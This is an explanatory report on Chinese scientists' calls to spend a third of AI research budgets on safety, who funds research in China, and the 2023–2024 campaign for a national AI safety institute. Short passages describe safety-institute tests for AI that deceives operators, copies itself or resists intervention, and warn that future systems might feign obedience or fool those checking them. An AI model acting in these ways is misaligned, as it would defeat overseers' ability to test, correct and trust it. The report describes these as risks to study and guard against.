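# Chinese scientists' calls for AI safety funding and a national AI safety institute, and what followed

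## The scientists, the funding system and the idea of a safety institute

AI safety research is the study of how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm through accident, misuse or a loss of human control. Since 2023 some of China's best-known computer scientists and policy scholars have called for more of it. They and foreign colleagues have asked AI developers and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Several have also argued at home for a Chinese AI safety institute, a government-backed body that studies, tests or sets guidance on the risks of advanced AI. In February 2025 eight Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) as China's counterpart to AI safety institutes abroad.

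Judging what came of these efforts requires knowing how close the advocates are to the government and which offices control research funding. It also requires care with the Chinese word for "safety", which has a broader meaning than the English word.

### The advocates

The most eminent of them is Andrew Yao (姚期智), China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Elmgren and Guest write in *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?* that he spent his childhood in Shanghai and Taiwan, was educated in the United States, and later returned to China, where he took citizenship. He now heads the Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences and the new College of AI at Tsinghua University in Beijing. President Xi Jinping has sent him a public letter of praise, and he seems to get a hearing because of this prestige more than any government post. Yao also helps convene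 the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), meetings of Chinese and foreign scientists that issue joint statements.

Zhang Ya-Qin (张亚勤), a former president of the search and AI company Baidu, is dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research. He was a senior adviser to the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review commissioned by the British government, but his channels to Chinese officials are less visible than those of the others.

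Xue Lan (薛澜), a policy scholar who leads Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, has the most direct access to the central government. He chaired the expert committee on AI governance that advises the Ministry of Science and Technology. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) calls him an important external adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet.

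Zeng Yi (曾毅) sits on the same committee. He is a professor at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, where he works on brain-inspired AI and AI ethics, and he has briefed the UN Security Council on AI risks. Since mid-2024 he has also run a municipal body, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI).

Fu Ying (傅莹), the group's diplomat, is a former vice minister of foreign affairs. She leads Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, which has long held talks with American think tanks on AI and national security. In 2019 she led the drafting of a set of AI principles, one of which was that AI should be safe and controllable.

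### Advice and its limits

Four of these five people work at one university. Academics are among the main channels through which policy ideas reach the Chinese leadership, according to Singer and colleagues. They supply technical knowledge and news of what other countries are doing, and many of them advise senior Party figures. The Party also influences academics. University presidents are generally Party officials, so research priorities rarely stray far from national ones. Professors such as Xue are therefore not government spokesmen, but they don't speak entirely as private citizens either.

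Advisers cannot commit the state to a policy. In 2021, the expert committee that Xue chaired published ethical norms for AI, which called for AI to remain under human control at all times. China's binding rules from the same period instead covered recommendation algorithms in 2021, deepfakes in 2022 and generative AI services in 2023. Officials' immediate concern was what these systems would show the public.

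The long-discussed national AI law is another case in which scholars had good access and detailed texts but did not make the decision. In *AI Policy in China*, a 2024 talk for the Beijing social enterprise Concordia AI, Ng described two drafts by Chinese legal scholars, both with provisions on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time). One of the drafting teams worked under a member of the UN's advisory body on AI. But by then a senior official of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, had suggested a preference for existing regulations and local trials over quick national legislation.

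A statement about research budgets signed by Yao or Xue does not bind any ministry. Officials may well learn something from it, since they know the signatories and sometimes consult them. But showing that the government set a budget, issued a regulation or made a staffing decision requires separate evidence.

### What a safety institute does

The institutes that the Chinese advocates had in mind date from the autumn of 2023. On 26 October, as the British government prepared for a summit at Bletchley Park on the risks of frontier AI, the prime minister announced an AI Safety Institute, according to technology secretary Donelan's *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (2023). The United States announced its own institute on 1 November, the summit's first day. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2023) placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement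 and standards agency. The British institute opened the next day. It grew out of a Frontier AI Taskforce that had spent four months building a testing team, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*.

Britain invited China to the AI Safety Summit despite considerable controversy, and Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, led the Chinese delegation. Wu said Beijing was ready to collaborate more on an international governance framework, the South China Morning Post reported in *China, US and EU agree to work together on artificial intelligence safety* (2023). The guest list, published by the UK government as *AI Safety Summit* (2023), also included the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Concordia AI, Alibaba and Tencent.

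China was one of 28 countries that, along with the European Union, agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government. They warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and committed to an agenda that includes "developing relevant public sector capability and scientific research". For China, this was an early official endorsement of the idea that states should build their own expertise on frontier risk. However, the declaration specifies no amount of funding and does not require any country to found an institute.

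What such an institute is for comes out most fully in the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the British founding paper. It gives the institute three jobs: testing advanced AI systems, doing basic safety research, and passing information between companies, governments and the public. The planned tests fell into four groups:

- abilities that could help an attacker, for instance in cybercrime or in biological and chemical science
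- effects on society, such as bias, manipulation and damage to trust in institutions
- the strength of a system's own safeguards, which testers try to break
- loss of control, where testers look for an ability to deceive human operators, to copy itself or to resist attempts to intervene

One argument for government testing was that developers ran most of the existing tests themselves, and outsiders could not verify the results. Another was that only a state has the secret knowledge about weapons that some tests require.

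The American plan put more weight on guidelines and technical standards. Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024), in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, compare the British, American and Japanese institutes and find research, standards and cooperation at the core of all three, with safety testing at the centre of each. They also find that none of the three has regulatory powers. The British paper is explicit about this: the institute "is not a regulator", will not certify any system as safe and takes no responsibility for decisions to release one. Companies share information with it voluntarily. This matters for any comparison with China, because a Chinese body without power to block a model would be no weaker in that respect than the British original. (The EU's AI Office, which does regulate, is the exception among the early bodies.)

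The foreign institutes that China might have copied have also changed. Britain has renamed its body the AI Security Institute. The American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 and has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In November 2026 it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, ABC News reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). The institutes' international network, which has ten members and does not include China, removed "safety" from its name in December 2025. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to the network's evolving priorities.

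### A new agency or a network

A government that wants a safety institute can set up a new unit or divide the task among several existing organisations. Britain and the United States each set up a new unit with its own name, staff and budget, though the American one is part of an older agency. Canada, France and India took the second approach, according to Singer and colleagues.

Assembling an institute from existing bodies is quick, draws on people who already know the subject, and spares the government from choosing one winner among rival laboratories and universities. The last advantage matters in China, where several institutions were already doing parts of the job before any national body existed. Elmgren and Guest's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts* (2024) identified five as the most promising partners for foreign institutes. For testing, it named the China Academy of Information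 and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, and the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory. For standards, it named TC260, the national committee on cybersecurity standards. For international contact, it named Xue's institute at Tsinghua and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a government-backed laboratory.

The drawback of a network is that it is hard to tell what is new. A new agency's staff and funding are all either additions or at least visible transfers, whereas a network begins with the work its members were already doing. Araujo and colleagues could not tell whether an early grouping called the Chinese AI Safety Network had contributed to the projects described on its website, or whether its member institutions would have done the work anyway.

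### Who can pay for research, and who can direct it

Without an order from China's top leaders, no single office could move a third of the country's AI research spending into safety, because too many organizations control the money.

| Funder | What it pays for or directs | Where safety work could come in |
|---|---|---|
| National Natural Science Foundation of China (NSFC) | Competitive grants for basic research, mostly to scientists in universities and institutes | Individual projects or special calls on safety topics |
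| Ministry of Science and Technology | National research programmes and priorities; oversight of the NSFC | Safety topics within large AI programmes |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Industrial policy, and institutes of its own such as CAICT | Testing, industry standards, technical services |
| National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planner | National plans and large investment projects | Priorities in plans; conditions on investment |
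| Cities and provinces | Local laboratories, computing power, support for companies | Municipal bodies such as Beijing-AISI |
| Companies | Their own research and development | Safety teams, model testing, joint work with universities |

The NSFC funds researchers but does not run national AI policy. The NDRC can put a phrase into a plan that ministries and provinces then act on, without funding scientists itself. The science ministry is the obvious place to send a request about research budgets, but it no longer decides on them alone, because a reorganisation in 2023 placed it under a Communist Party commission and removed it from the day-to-day selection of projects.

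Cities matter more than a foreigner might expect. Ng points out that China has long tried out policies locally before adopting them nationally, and counted six provincial-level governments that had issued policies on large AI models by 2024. Those policies mainly promote development but also include provisions on ethics and safety testing.

Safety spending is hardest to measure at companies. Large listed companies such as Alibaba and Tencent publish their total research spending, which doesn't show how much goes to safety. Some of their spending is also required by regulation. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, leads on most of the binding AI rules, which require a developer to register its model and carry out a safety self-assessment. Whether the cost of complying counts as safety spending in the scientists' sense depends on what the assessment covers.

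### Anquan: one word for safety and security

The Chinese word in all these rules, plans and institute names is *anquan* (安全), which means both "safety", as in preventing accidents, and "security", as in keeping out attackers or protecting the state. Chinese institutions switch between the two in their own translations. At CnAISDA's launch in Paris, its organisers handed out a statement in Chinese and English, which Singer and colleagues reprint. The Chinese text uses the phrase 人工智能安全技术, "AI *anquan* technology", three times. The English version has "AI safety technologies" in a call for countries to invest more, "AI security research networks" in a proposal for international networks, and only "technological safeguard" in the remaining place.

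*Anquan* can also mean content security, a sense with no close English equivalent. Content security means keeping what an AI system produces within China's political and legal limits on speech. It was the main purpose of the *anquan* assessments that the 2023 rules on generative AI require. In February 2024, TC260 issued a technical document on how companies should carry out these assessments. The document advised developers to watch for long-term dangers such as deception, self-replication and help with biological weapons, but Ng found no concrete tests for them in it. The first draft of the national standard that was to follow left these dangers out.

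If a ministry budgeted for "research on AI *anquan* technology", to use the phrase from the Paris statement, the money could go to testing whether a model will help a novice make a pathogen, which is clearly frontier safety research. It could just as easily pay for protecting data centres from hackers, or for filters that keep a chatbot off forbidden political subjects. The budget title would not show which, and sometimes the work itself is hard to classify too. CAICT's testing platform, Fangsheng, checks models for gender bias, violent content and offences against "public order and morality", and according to *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, one of its benchmarks apparently also looks for signs of an AI demanding rights.

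## The call to spend one third of AI research budgets on safety

In October 2023, shortly before the Bletchley summit, two groups of scientists asked companies and governments to spend at least one third of their AI research budgets on safety. The groups published within a week of each other, and both included Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin.

### Two texts from October 2023

The first text, *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), was a short consensus paper with 24 authors, three of them Turing Award winners. It describes what could go wrong with advanced AI and proposes priorities for research and regulation. Insurance Journal (2023) opened its 24 October report with the paper's request for money. *Science* published a revised version in May 2024 as *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress*.

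The second text came out of the first IDAIS meeting, which Yao, Zhang, Yoshua Bengio and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell convened at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a partner in the event, released the statement on 31 October. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) has the full text in English and Chinese, with 19 signatories. Most of the statement concerns regulation: compulsory registration of powerful models, independent audits, and red lines, with immediate shutdown for any system that crosses them. The request for funding comes in the last sentence.

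Six people at Chinese institutions put their names to one text or both.

| Name | Institution in October 2023 | Ditchley statement | Paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew Yao | Tsinghua University | Signed | Coauthor |
| Zhang Ya-Qin | Tsinghua University | Signed | Coauthor |
| Zeng Yi | Chinese Academy of Sciences | Signed | |
| Zhang Hongjiang (张宏江) | Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (chairman) | Signed | |
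| Xue Lan | Tsinghua University | | Coauthor |
| Gao Qiqi (高奇琦) | East China University of Political Science and Law | | Coauthor |

Fu Ying signed neither, and nor did any serving executive of a Chinese AI company. All four Chinese coauthors stayed on the *Science* version.

### Who should pay, and for what

People often treat the two requests as one, but the wording differs in ways that would matter to anyone drawing up a budget.

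| | Ditchley statement | Paper, October 2023 | *Science* version, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | "leading AI developers" | "major tech companies" | Same |
| Public bodies | "government agencies" | "public funders" | Same |
| Minimum | "one third" for developers, "at least the same proportion" for governments | "at least one-third" | Same |
| Of what total | Developers' "AI R&D"; no total given for governments | "their AI R&D budget" | Same |
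| For what work | "AI safety" for developers; academic and non-profit "AI safety and governance research" for governments | "ensuring safety and ethical use" | Safety and ethical use, together with a list of research problems |

The Ditchley signatories ask developers to spend a third of their own research and development (R&D) money on safety, and governments to fund safety and governance research at universities and non-profit groups in "the same proportion". That phrase most naturally means a third of everything a government spends on AI research. But the signatories don't specify the total, and a cautious official could take it to mean a third of grants to universities and non-profits, a much smaller sum.

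Bengio and colleagues make the same request of companies and funders, and its purpose is broader than the Ditchley statement's. It includes "ethical use", which covers present harms such as discrimination by algorithms. They decline to rank these harms against future dangers because, they say, the two often share mechanisms and solutions. A grant to study biased hiring software would therefore count towards the third they ask for. It would fit less easily under the Ditchley statement's description of the research needed, which is alignment with designers' intent and social norms, robustness against attackers and rare failures, and human control.

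The paper also calls the share "comparable to their funding for AI capabilities", which is imprecise. The two amounts would be equal only if capabilities research also received a third of the budget and other work, such as product development, received the rest.

The English version of the Ditchley statement asks developers to spend on "AI safety", while the Chinese version asks them to spend on 人工智能安全研究, "AI *anquan* research". The word "research" seems to exclude running costs such as the staff who monitor a chatbot for abuse. *Anquan* can mean "security" as well as "safety", so the Chinese could include security research that the English leaves out, but the preceding sentences on alignment and human control make it fairly clear that the signatories meant safety.

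In the *Science* version, Bengio and colleagues asked the same groups for the same one-third share and tied the money more closely to their list of research problems. They added several problems to the October paper's five, including risk assessment and resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harmful uses of AI. The longer list makes it easier for funders to spend a third of their budgets on safety, but also to claim that they already do. Besides grants, Bengio and colleagues now suggested prizes and advance market commitments, which are promises to buy a product once somebody has made it.

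None of the three texts contains a deadline, an accounting rule or a penalty.

### The argument for so large a share

The paper argues that AI is advancing faster than safety research and governance. Companies are competing to build general systems that match or exceed people at most cognitive work, and they have the cash to make their largest training runs 100 to 1,000 times bigger. Bengio and colleagues conclude that AI may outperform people in many critical domains "within this decade or the next", but nobody knows how to align such systems reliably with complex values. If highly autonomous systems arrived today, they write, researchers could neither make them safe nor properly test whether they were. Governments took decades to acknowledge and confront climate change, and a similar delay could be too long for AI.

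The argument so far supports more safety research, but it would be compatible with a modest increase. The case for a large, separate budget rests on the authors' claim that advances in capabilities are unlikely to solve some safety problems and may make a few worse. Their first example is oversight, since a more capable system is better at finding the weak points in a test and can produce false answers that convince the people checking them. They also cite interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, because developers still examine large models mostly by trial and error. Developers also tend to discover dangerous abilities late, during training or well after release. Future systems might learn to feign obedience, a failure that researchers in 2023 knew mainly from theory.

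If that claim is right, a laboratory that doubles its capabilities budget and leaves its safety budget alone falls further behind on safety. This is probably why the request is for a proportion, although the authors don't say so. A fixed sum would shrink relative to AI budgets as they grew.

The Ditchley signatories add an economic reason, calling AI safety "a global public good" that public and private money should support and whose advances should be shared widely. To economists, a public good benefits people whether or not they paid for it, so each has a reason to wait for somebody else to pay. A company that discovers how to detect deception in its models bears the whole cost, while its competitors get much of the benefit. That helps explain why the signatories address their request to governments as well as companies.

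The case for spending a third depends largely on whether improving AI also makes it safer. People who think it mostly does will find a third excessive, while those who expect more capable systems to be harder to check will see little reason to limit the share to a third.

### What one third would do to a budget

If one third of an AI research budget goes to safety, two thirds is left for other research, so safety receives half as much as everything else.

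A hypothetical company spends 100 million yuan a year on AI research, with 2 million going to safety and 98 million to other work. It can raise safety's share by moving money within that budget, or by adding new money for safety while keeping its other research spending the same. The table shows both options for a target of one third and for two lower targets that Chinese scientists have proposed.

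| Target (hypothetical company, million yuan) | Fixed total of 100: safety | Fixed total of 100: other research | Other research kept at 98: safety | Other research kept at 98: new total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (now) | 2 | 98 | 2 | 100 |
| 10% | 10 | 90 | 10.9 | 108.9 |
| 20% | 20 | 80 | 24.5 | 122.5 |
| One third | 33.3 | 66.7 | 49 | 147 |

If its total research budget stays fixed, the company has to raise safety spending almost seventeenfold to reach one third and cut its other research by about 32 percent. If it makes no cuts, it has to raise safety spending more than twenty-fourfold and its total budget by 47 percent. Without cuts, each additional percentage point also requires more new money than the last. Going from 2 to 10 percent takes about 9 million, and going from 20 percent to one third takes 24.5 million.

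A developer whose research budget is growing quickly can reach one third without cutting its other research, though that research would stop growing in the meantime. Suppose the company's budget grows by 20 percent a year and all of the increase goes to safety. After two years the total is 144 million and safety has 46 million, or 32 percent, and safety's share passes a third during the following year. At 50 percent growth, it passes a third within one year.

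### Why a third, and a third of what?

Neither group explains how it arrived at the figure. An economist would want to fund safety until another yuan would do more good elsewhere, which requires some idea of how quickly returns on safety research diminish. The one-third call isn't based on such an estimate. Bengio and colleagues mention medicines, finance and nuclear energy as industries where regulation reduces risk, but they don't use those industries' safety spending as a benchmark. They say only briefly that the stakes are very high and that safety deserves funding on a similar scale to capabilities.

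A better defence than theirs is that the starting point is so low that the exact target hardly matters yet. The *Science* version includes an estimate that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications concern safety. Publications are a poor guide to spending, since companies don't publish much of their most expensive work. But if safety's share of spending is anywhere near that range, a funder moving towards a third would pass 10 and 20 percent first and could reconsider along the way. This defence supports a large increase but doesn't justify one third specifically, which remains a round figure that is easy to remember and campaign for.

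Defining safety work is harder than choosing what share of the budget it should get. The authors offer a list of problems, based on the idea that safety research deals with what better capabilities won't fix by themselves. This idea helps classify research topics but is less useful for classifying spending, because a single training run may teach a model both to follow instructions, which makes it more commercially valuable, and to refuse to help with a weapon, which makes it safer. Robustness research also serves both purposes, since customers want a product that doesn't break in unfamiliar conditions.

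A stricter rule would count only spending that a company would not have made for commercial or legal reasons. That would answer the objection in principle, but neither group proposes it, and an auditor would have to guess what the company would have spent without the rule.

In China, the definition also has to deal with *anquan* in the sense of content security. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) describes a test in which staff asked Chinese chatbots, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. The models from Zhipu AI and DeepSeek returned template answers that named no programmes. China's sample questions for red-teaming (deliberate attempts to draw out forbidden answers) list the subject under "undermining national unity". A company could honestly count the engineers who work on such refusals as *anquan* staff.

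### Who would do the research?

In 2024, China had too few AI safety specialists to absorb anywhere near a third of its AI research money. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted technical papers on frontier model safety that had substantial Chinese authorship, and identified 11 key research groups, most of them at universities. To qualify, a group needed at least one researcher who had guided three or more of these papers, judged by being listed among the last two or three authors.

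The field was small but growing quickly. Chinese researchers produced nearly 15 frontier safety papers a month in the six months before the May 2024 report, up from an average of 6 a month in the seven months before that. The papers concentrated on alignment, with very little on the interpretability of frontier models, so a funder would have found almost no work on some topics.

Lack of money appears to have been one of the constraints on safety research. Fu Jie, who works on interpretability, told Sixth Tone in *AI Is Taking Off in China. So Are Worries About Its Future* (2024) that he spent less than 30 percent of his time on safety, partly because he could not find adequate funding, especially from industry. He said many colleagues relied on their own motivation and volunteered their time. He also wanted some assurance that safety work would not hold back a researcher's career. By July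 2025 Fu had a post at Shanghai AI Laboratory, according to the signatory list in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*. This is only one case, but it is consistent with the view that researchers follow jobs and grants.

Bengio and colleagues want existing AI researchers to change what they work on, writing that safety problems "must become central to our field". The Ditchley signatories appeal to researchers in other disciplines as well. This enlarges the pool of potential safety researchers from a few groups to the whole profession. But requiring labs to spend a third of their budgets on safety within a year would mostly fund hurried work by people new to the subject, and neither October text sets a schedule. A phased increase is the obvious remedy. The IDAIS signatories moved towards one in 2024, when they asked for safety funds that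 would "scale to" a large size and help build research capacity.

Fu raised a deeper doubt. He told Sixth Tone that awareness had grown, but "we still don't know how to solve these safety problems". A funder could therefore spend the full share on safety without producing a breakthrough. Supporters of the call would presumably answer that ignorance is the reason to do research. That is fair, but a budget share still doesn't measure how safe the models are.

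### Relabelling and competition

A company under pressure to reach a third can relabel work it already does as safety. If the hypothetical company spends 18 million yuan on content filters, cybersecurity and regulatory compliance in addition to its 2 million on safety research, it can reach 20 percent by counting all of this as safety, without any new spending or research.

Outsiders would struggle to tell whether a company spent a third of its AI research budget on safety. In December 2023, Ni Xingjun (倪行军), a senior vice president at the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group, claimed that nearly 20 percent of its large-model technical staff worked on ethics. Concordia AI could not verify this independently, but it found partial support in an international standard for testing the security of language models, released in April 2024, whose lead authors all worked for Ant. The claim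 may well be accurate, but "ethics" could describe many kinds of work, and outsiders can infer little from a percentage of staff about what those people test or how much computing power they get.

Neither the Ditchley signatories nor Bengio and colleagues deal with relabelling directly, and their relevant proposals would check safety results more than spending. The signatories want third parties to audit frontier developers' information security and the safety of their models, and want developers to give the authorities detailed risk assessments. Bengio and colleagues ask companies to say in advance which measures they will take if a model shows a particular dangerous ability, and ask for independent scrutiny of those promises. A company that had inflated its safety budget by counting content filters might do badly in such an audit, but it could still publish the inflated figure. Catching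 that would take a common definition of safety spending, accounts divided by type of work, and someone with the right to inspect them.

Competition could discourage companies from spending a third on safety even if they are all honest. Suppose the hypothetical company has a rival of the same size that also spends 2 percent on safety. If only the first company raises its share to a third within a fixed budget, it has 66.7 million yuan left for other research, while its rival has 98 million, or 47 percent more. If both raise their share, neither falls behind the other, but both may fall behind a company abroad. Each company would accept the rule more readily if it were sure the others were following it, but a voluntary pledge does not provide that assurance.

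Bengio and colleagues answer this objection most fully, because they also see the race as part of the problem. They warn that without governance, companies and countries may "seek a competitive edge" by cutting corners on safety. They propose regulation that would make neglecting safety expensive. Developers would be legally liable for harms they could reasonably have foreseen and prevented, which they expect to create an incentive to invest in safety. For exceptionally capable systems, they say governments should be ready to require licences and to halt development. Under the Ditchley proposals, developers of the most advanced models would have to satisfy regulators before deployment that their systems will not cross the red lines. Companies would then have to pay for adequate safety research before they could sell their systems.

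If those rules existed, however, they would have most of the effect, and the one-third figure would matter less. Neither group asks governments to require companies to spend that share on safety.

Chinese legal scholars have proposed a gentler measure in a model AI law from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. According to Concordia AI, the law would give developers and providers tax credits for safety and governance work. A credit lowers the cost of safety research without fixing its amount, so a company loses less by funding it when its competitors don't. It also gives companies a financial reason to relabel other work as safety work, so the law would need a tighter definition of safety work than any of the three texts provides.

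Public funders are in an easier position because they have no customers to lose, but they answer to governments that compete with one another. Singer and colleagues note that the immediate priority of China's leaders has been to promote AI innovation for economic growth. A ministry that moved a third of its AI grants to safety would have to justify that choice against this priority. It could argue that safer systems spread faster because people trust them, which may persuade Chinese leaders more than a warning about human extinction.

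### Smaller figures for Chinese audiences

In China, some signatories asked for less. In late November 2023, about a month after signing the one-third call, Zhang Ya-Qin proposed that 10 percent of capital go to AI safety. Sixth Tone, which reports this figure, also reports that Lee Kai-Fu (李开复) proposed that at least a fifth of researchers work on safety. Lee, a former head of Google in China, had founded the AI company 01.AI that year. *The State of AI Safety in China* lists Zhang Hongjiang, another Ditchley signatory, as also supporting a minimum for companies, and puts all three men's figures between 10 and 20 percent.

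The 10 percent proposal is therefore well attested, but Zhang was referring to a share of capital, whereas the one-third call in the October texts refers to research budgets. If a start-up spends 30 percent of its capital on research, 10 percent of its capital equals a third of its research budget. If it spends nearly all its capital on research, 10 percent of capital is only about a tenth of that budget. Lee's figure was a share of researchers, and a fifth of the researchers might receive much less than a fifth of the money, because computing power is a large part of the cost of frontier AI and a team can have many staff but few chips.

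Neither source gives Zhang's reason for choosing a lower number. He may by then have been thinking of what a company might agree to. Without cuts elsewhere, the hypothetical company in the table above needs about 9 percent more money to reach a tenth and 47 percent more to reach a third. Lee would have had to meet his own proposed minimum, since he ran a company that built large models.

According to Concordia AI, the idea of a minimum share for safety had been essentially absent from Chinese discussion before this. By May 2024 it had some support, mainly within a small circle of influential experts. Several of them had already signed the international texts, so the domestic proposals are weaker evidence of a wider change in opinion than a list of names might suggest.

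### The demand in later IDAIS statements

The second IDAIS meeting took place in Beijing in March 2024. According to Concordia AI, its statement, like the first, called for at least a third of corporate and government AI research money to go to safety. The new signatories included Fu Ying; Xue Lan; Zhang Peng (张鹏), the chief executive of Zhipu AI; and Li Hang (李航), ByteDance's head of research, who signed in a personal capacity. People who ran AI development at Chinese companies had now endorsed a spending target that would apply to companies like theirs, though their signatures did not commit the companies to anything.

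On the second day the scientists met senior Chinese officials and chief executives, including Lee. FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* reports that officials "expressed enthusiasm about the consensus statement". The subjects it lists are the red lines, existential risks and international cooperation. It does not mention budgets, so the officials' enthusiasm is not evidence that they accepted a spending share for safety.

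The demand changed in Venice that September, when IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) proposed a series of Global AI Safety and Verification Funds. States, philanthropists, companies and experts would set up the funds to pay for independent research. The signatories wanted the funds to grow to "a significant fraction" of the world's spending on AI research and development. Part of the money would go to verification, meaning methods that would let a state check what developers and other states say about their AI systems. They also asked states to give their AI safety institutes sufficient resources.

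The Venice version addresses some of the objections to the one-third call. Money in an independent fund is harder to relabel than money in a company's own accounts, and verification could eventually ease the fear that rivals are cheating. But the Venice version is less precise, because a government could defend almost any contribution as part of a significant fraction. Once people agree on definitions, anyone can check whether a budget has reached a third.

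The fourth meeting, in Shanghai in July 2025, dealt with AI systems that deceive their developers. IDAIS's summary of the statement lists three demands, none of which concerns the share of spending that goes to safety: that developers provide evidence of safety, that states agree on red lines they can verify, and that researchers develop systems that are safe by design.

At their fifth meeting, in London in April 2026, the scientists focused on AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse. In their statement, they asked governments to "fund sustained safety research" that strengthens safeguards against biological misuse. They also called for public investment in the long-term resilience of digital infrastructure, and for "sustained investment" from governments, industry and the research community, but gave no percentage. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026)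 reproduces the statement in Chinese and English.

The signatories may still support the one-third figure. The later meetings had narrower subjects, and a general budget rule would have been out of place in a statement about cyberattacks. Several of the Chinese advocates have continued to make the general case for safety funding elsewhere. Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Xue Lan sat on the steering committee for *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), together with Zhou Bowen (周伯文), the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory. The document's stated aim is to encourage enough investment for safety research to keep pace with capabilities.

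## The campaign for a Chinese AI safety institute, 2023 to 2025

Several of the scientists who were asking for AI safety funding also began to call for a national AI safety institute. A Chinese delegation was at Bletchley Park in November 2023 when Britain and the United States set up the first such institutes, and fifteen months later China presented a counterpart in Paris. The campaign was public for only the last eight of those months, and the record of it consists only of a panel discussion, some speeches, one phrase in a Party document and a slide.

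For the first half-year, nobody in China seems to have publicly called for an institute. Singer and colleagues, who drew on dozens of interviews for their history of CnAISDA, found no sign before June 2024 that China might create one. The government had its own diplomatic project, the Global AI Governance Initiative, published shortly before Bletchley. In May 2024 it sent representatives to the next AI summit, in Seoul, but Elmgren and Guest note that China did not sign the statement there in which other governments declared a "shared ambition to develop an international network" for the science of AI safety. The foreign institutes' network grew out of that statement, so China was outside it from the start.

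### Beijing and Shanghai, summer 2024

In June 2024, during a panel on AI safety at the annual conference of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), several Chinese speakers said they liked the idea of a Chinese AI safety institute. They were responding to comments by Max Tegmark, a physicist in the United States known for his warnings about AI. Singer and colleagues, who report the exchange, do not name the speakers or mention any proposal about who should found the institute, who should pay for it or whether it would test models.

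The warm answer to a foreign guest is weak evidence of a plan, but it does show that people could discuss the subject openly at BAAI, a state-funded institution. The Beijing city government and the Ministry of Science and Technology fund it, according to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, the full October 2024 study behind Elmgren and Guest's shorter pieces.

Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin went further in July. Elmgren and Guest write that both publicly advocated a Chinese institute at a conference, so that China could take part in the growing network of such bodies. This is the clearest case of leading scientists asking for an institute, but it rests on a single sentence that does not name the conference or quote the speakers.

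The likeliest occasion is the World AI Conference in Shanghai, where both men spoke, but the published summaries of their speeches mention no institute. Yao gave a keynote on 4 July at a forum run by Xue Lan's institute at Tsinghua, which is known as I-AIIG. As I-AIIG's *World Artificial Intelligence Conference 2024 • Forum on Frontier Artificial Intelligence Technologies* (2024) reports it, he called for basic research on safe AI, for methods of alignment and evaluation, and for a governance framework suited to Chinese conditions. Zhang spoke the next day at a forum held by Concordia AI. He proposed five measures, which Concordia AI (2024) lists:

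- governance in tiers
- ways to identify AI-generated content
- 10 percent of AI research and development for safety
- red lines for developing and using AI
- stronger channels of international communication

The last comes closest to an institute, though a telephone line between governments would also satisfy it. (The third is a firmer version of the 10 percent he had proposed in 2023, since it now applied to research and development, not to capital. At the same forum Ji Weidong, a professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, supported the full third.)

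Yao and Zhang may well have made the suggestion in a discussion that the summaries leave out. Elmgren and Guest follow the field closely and had no obvious reason to get this wrong. The record does not show how developed the proposal was. An institute set up to join a network needs a name, a director and a few staff to attend meetings, but one that can test a model for dangerous abilities also needs engineers, computing power and the developers' cooperation. Yao, at least, was concerned with more than diplomacy that week. Singer and colleagues quote him telling the World AI Conference that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated".

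Xue Lan made a milder appeal at Concordia AI's forum. He asked for more investment in safety research, and said he wanted China to be included in global discussions and to include others in its own initiatives. Mark Nitzberg, who runs Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley, told the same audience what an institute might do domestically, describing the American one as a central body for tracking and measuring harmful incidents.

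### What the Third Plenum decided

Later in July the Communist Party held its Third Plenum, where the leadership sets out its economic and social programme for the next five years. The resulting decision includes the goal of "establishing an AI safety supervision and regulation system", in the translation that Singer and colleagues use. They call this the Party's most authoritative endorsement of AI safety up to that point.

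The drafters did not define the risks. They placed the goal among large threats to public safety such as pandemics, natural disasters and cyberattacks, which suggests that they had more serious harms in mind than offensive chatbot output. But the official explanation of the decision refers to employment, privacy and "the norms of international relations". A senior official from Jiangsu province then wrote about the goal in the *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, calling for research on "frontier safety technology" and on keeping large general-purpose models controllable. One provincial official's article does not establish what the Party leadership meant, but it does show that a reading close to the scientists' own was acceptable in that newspaper.

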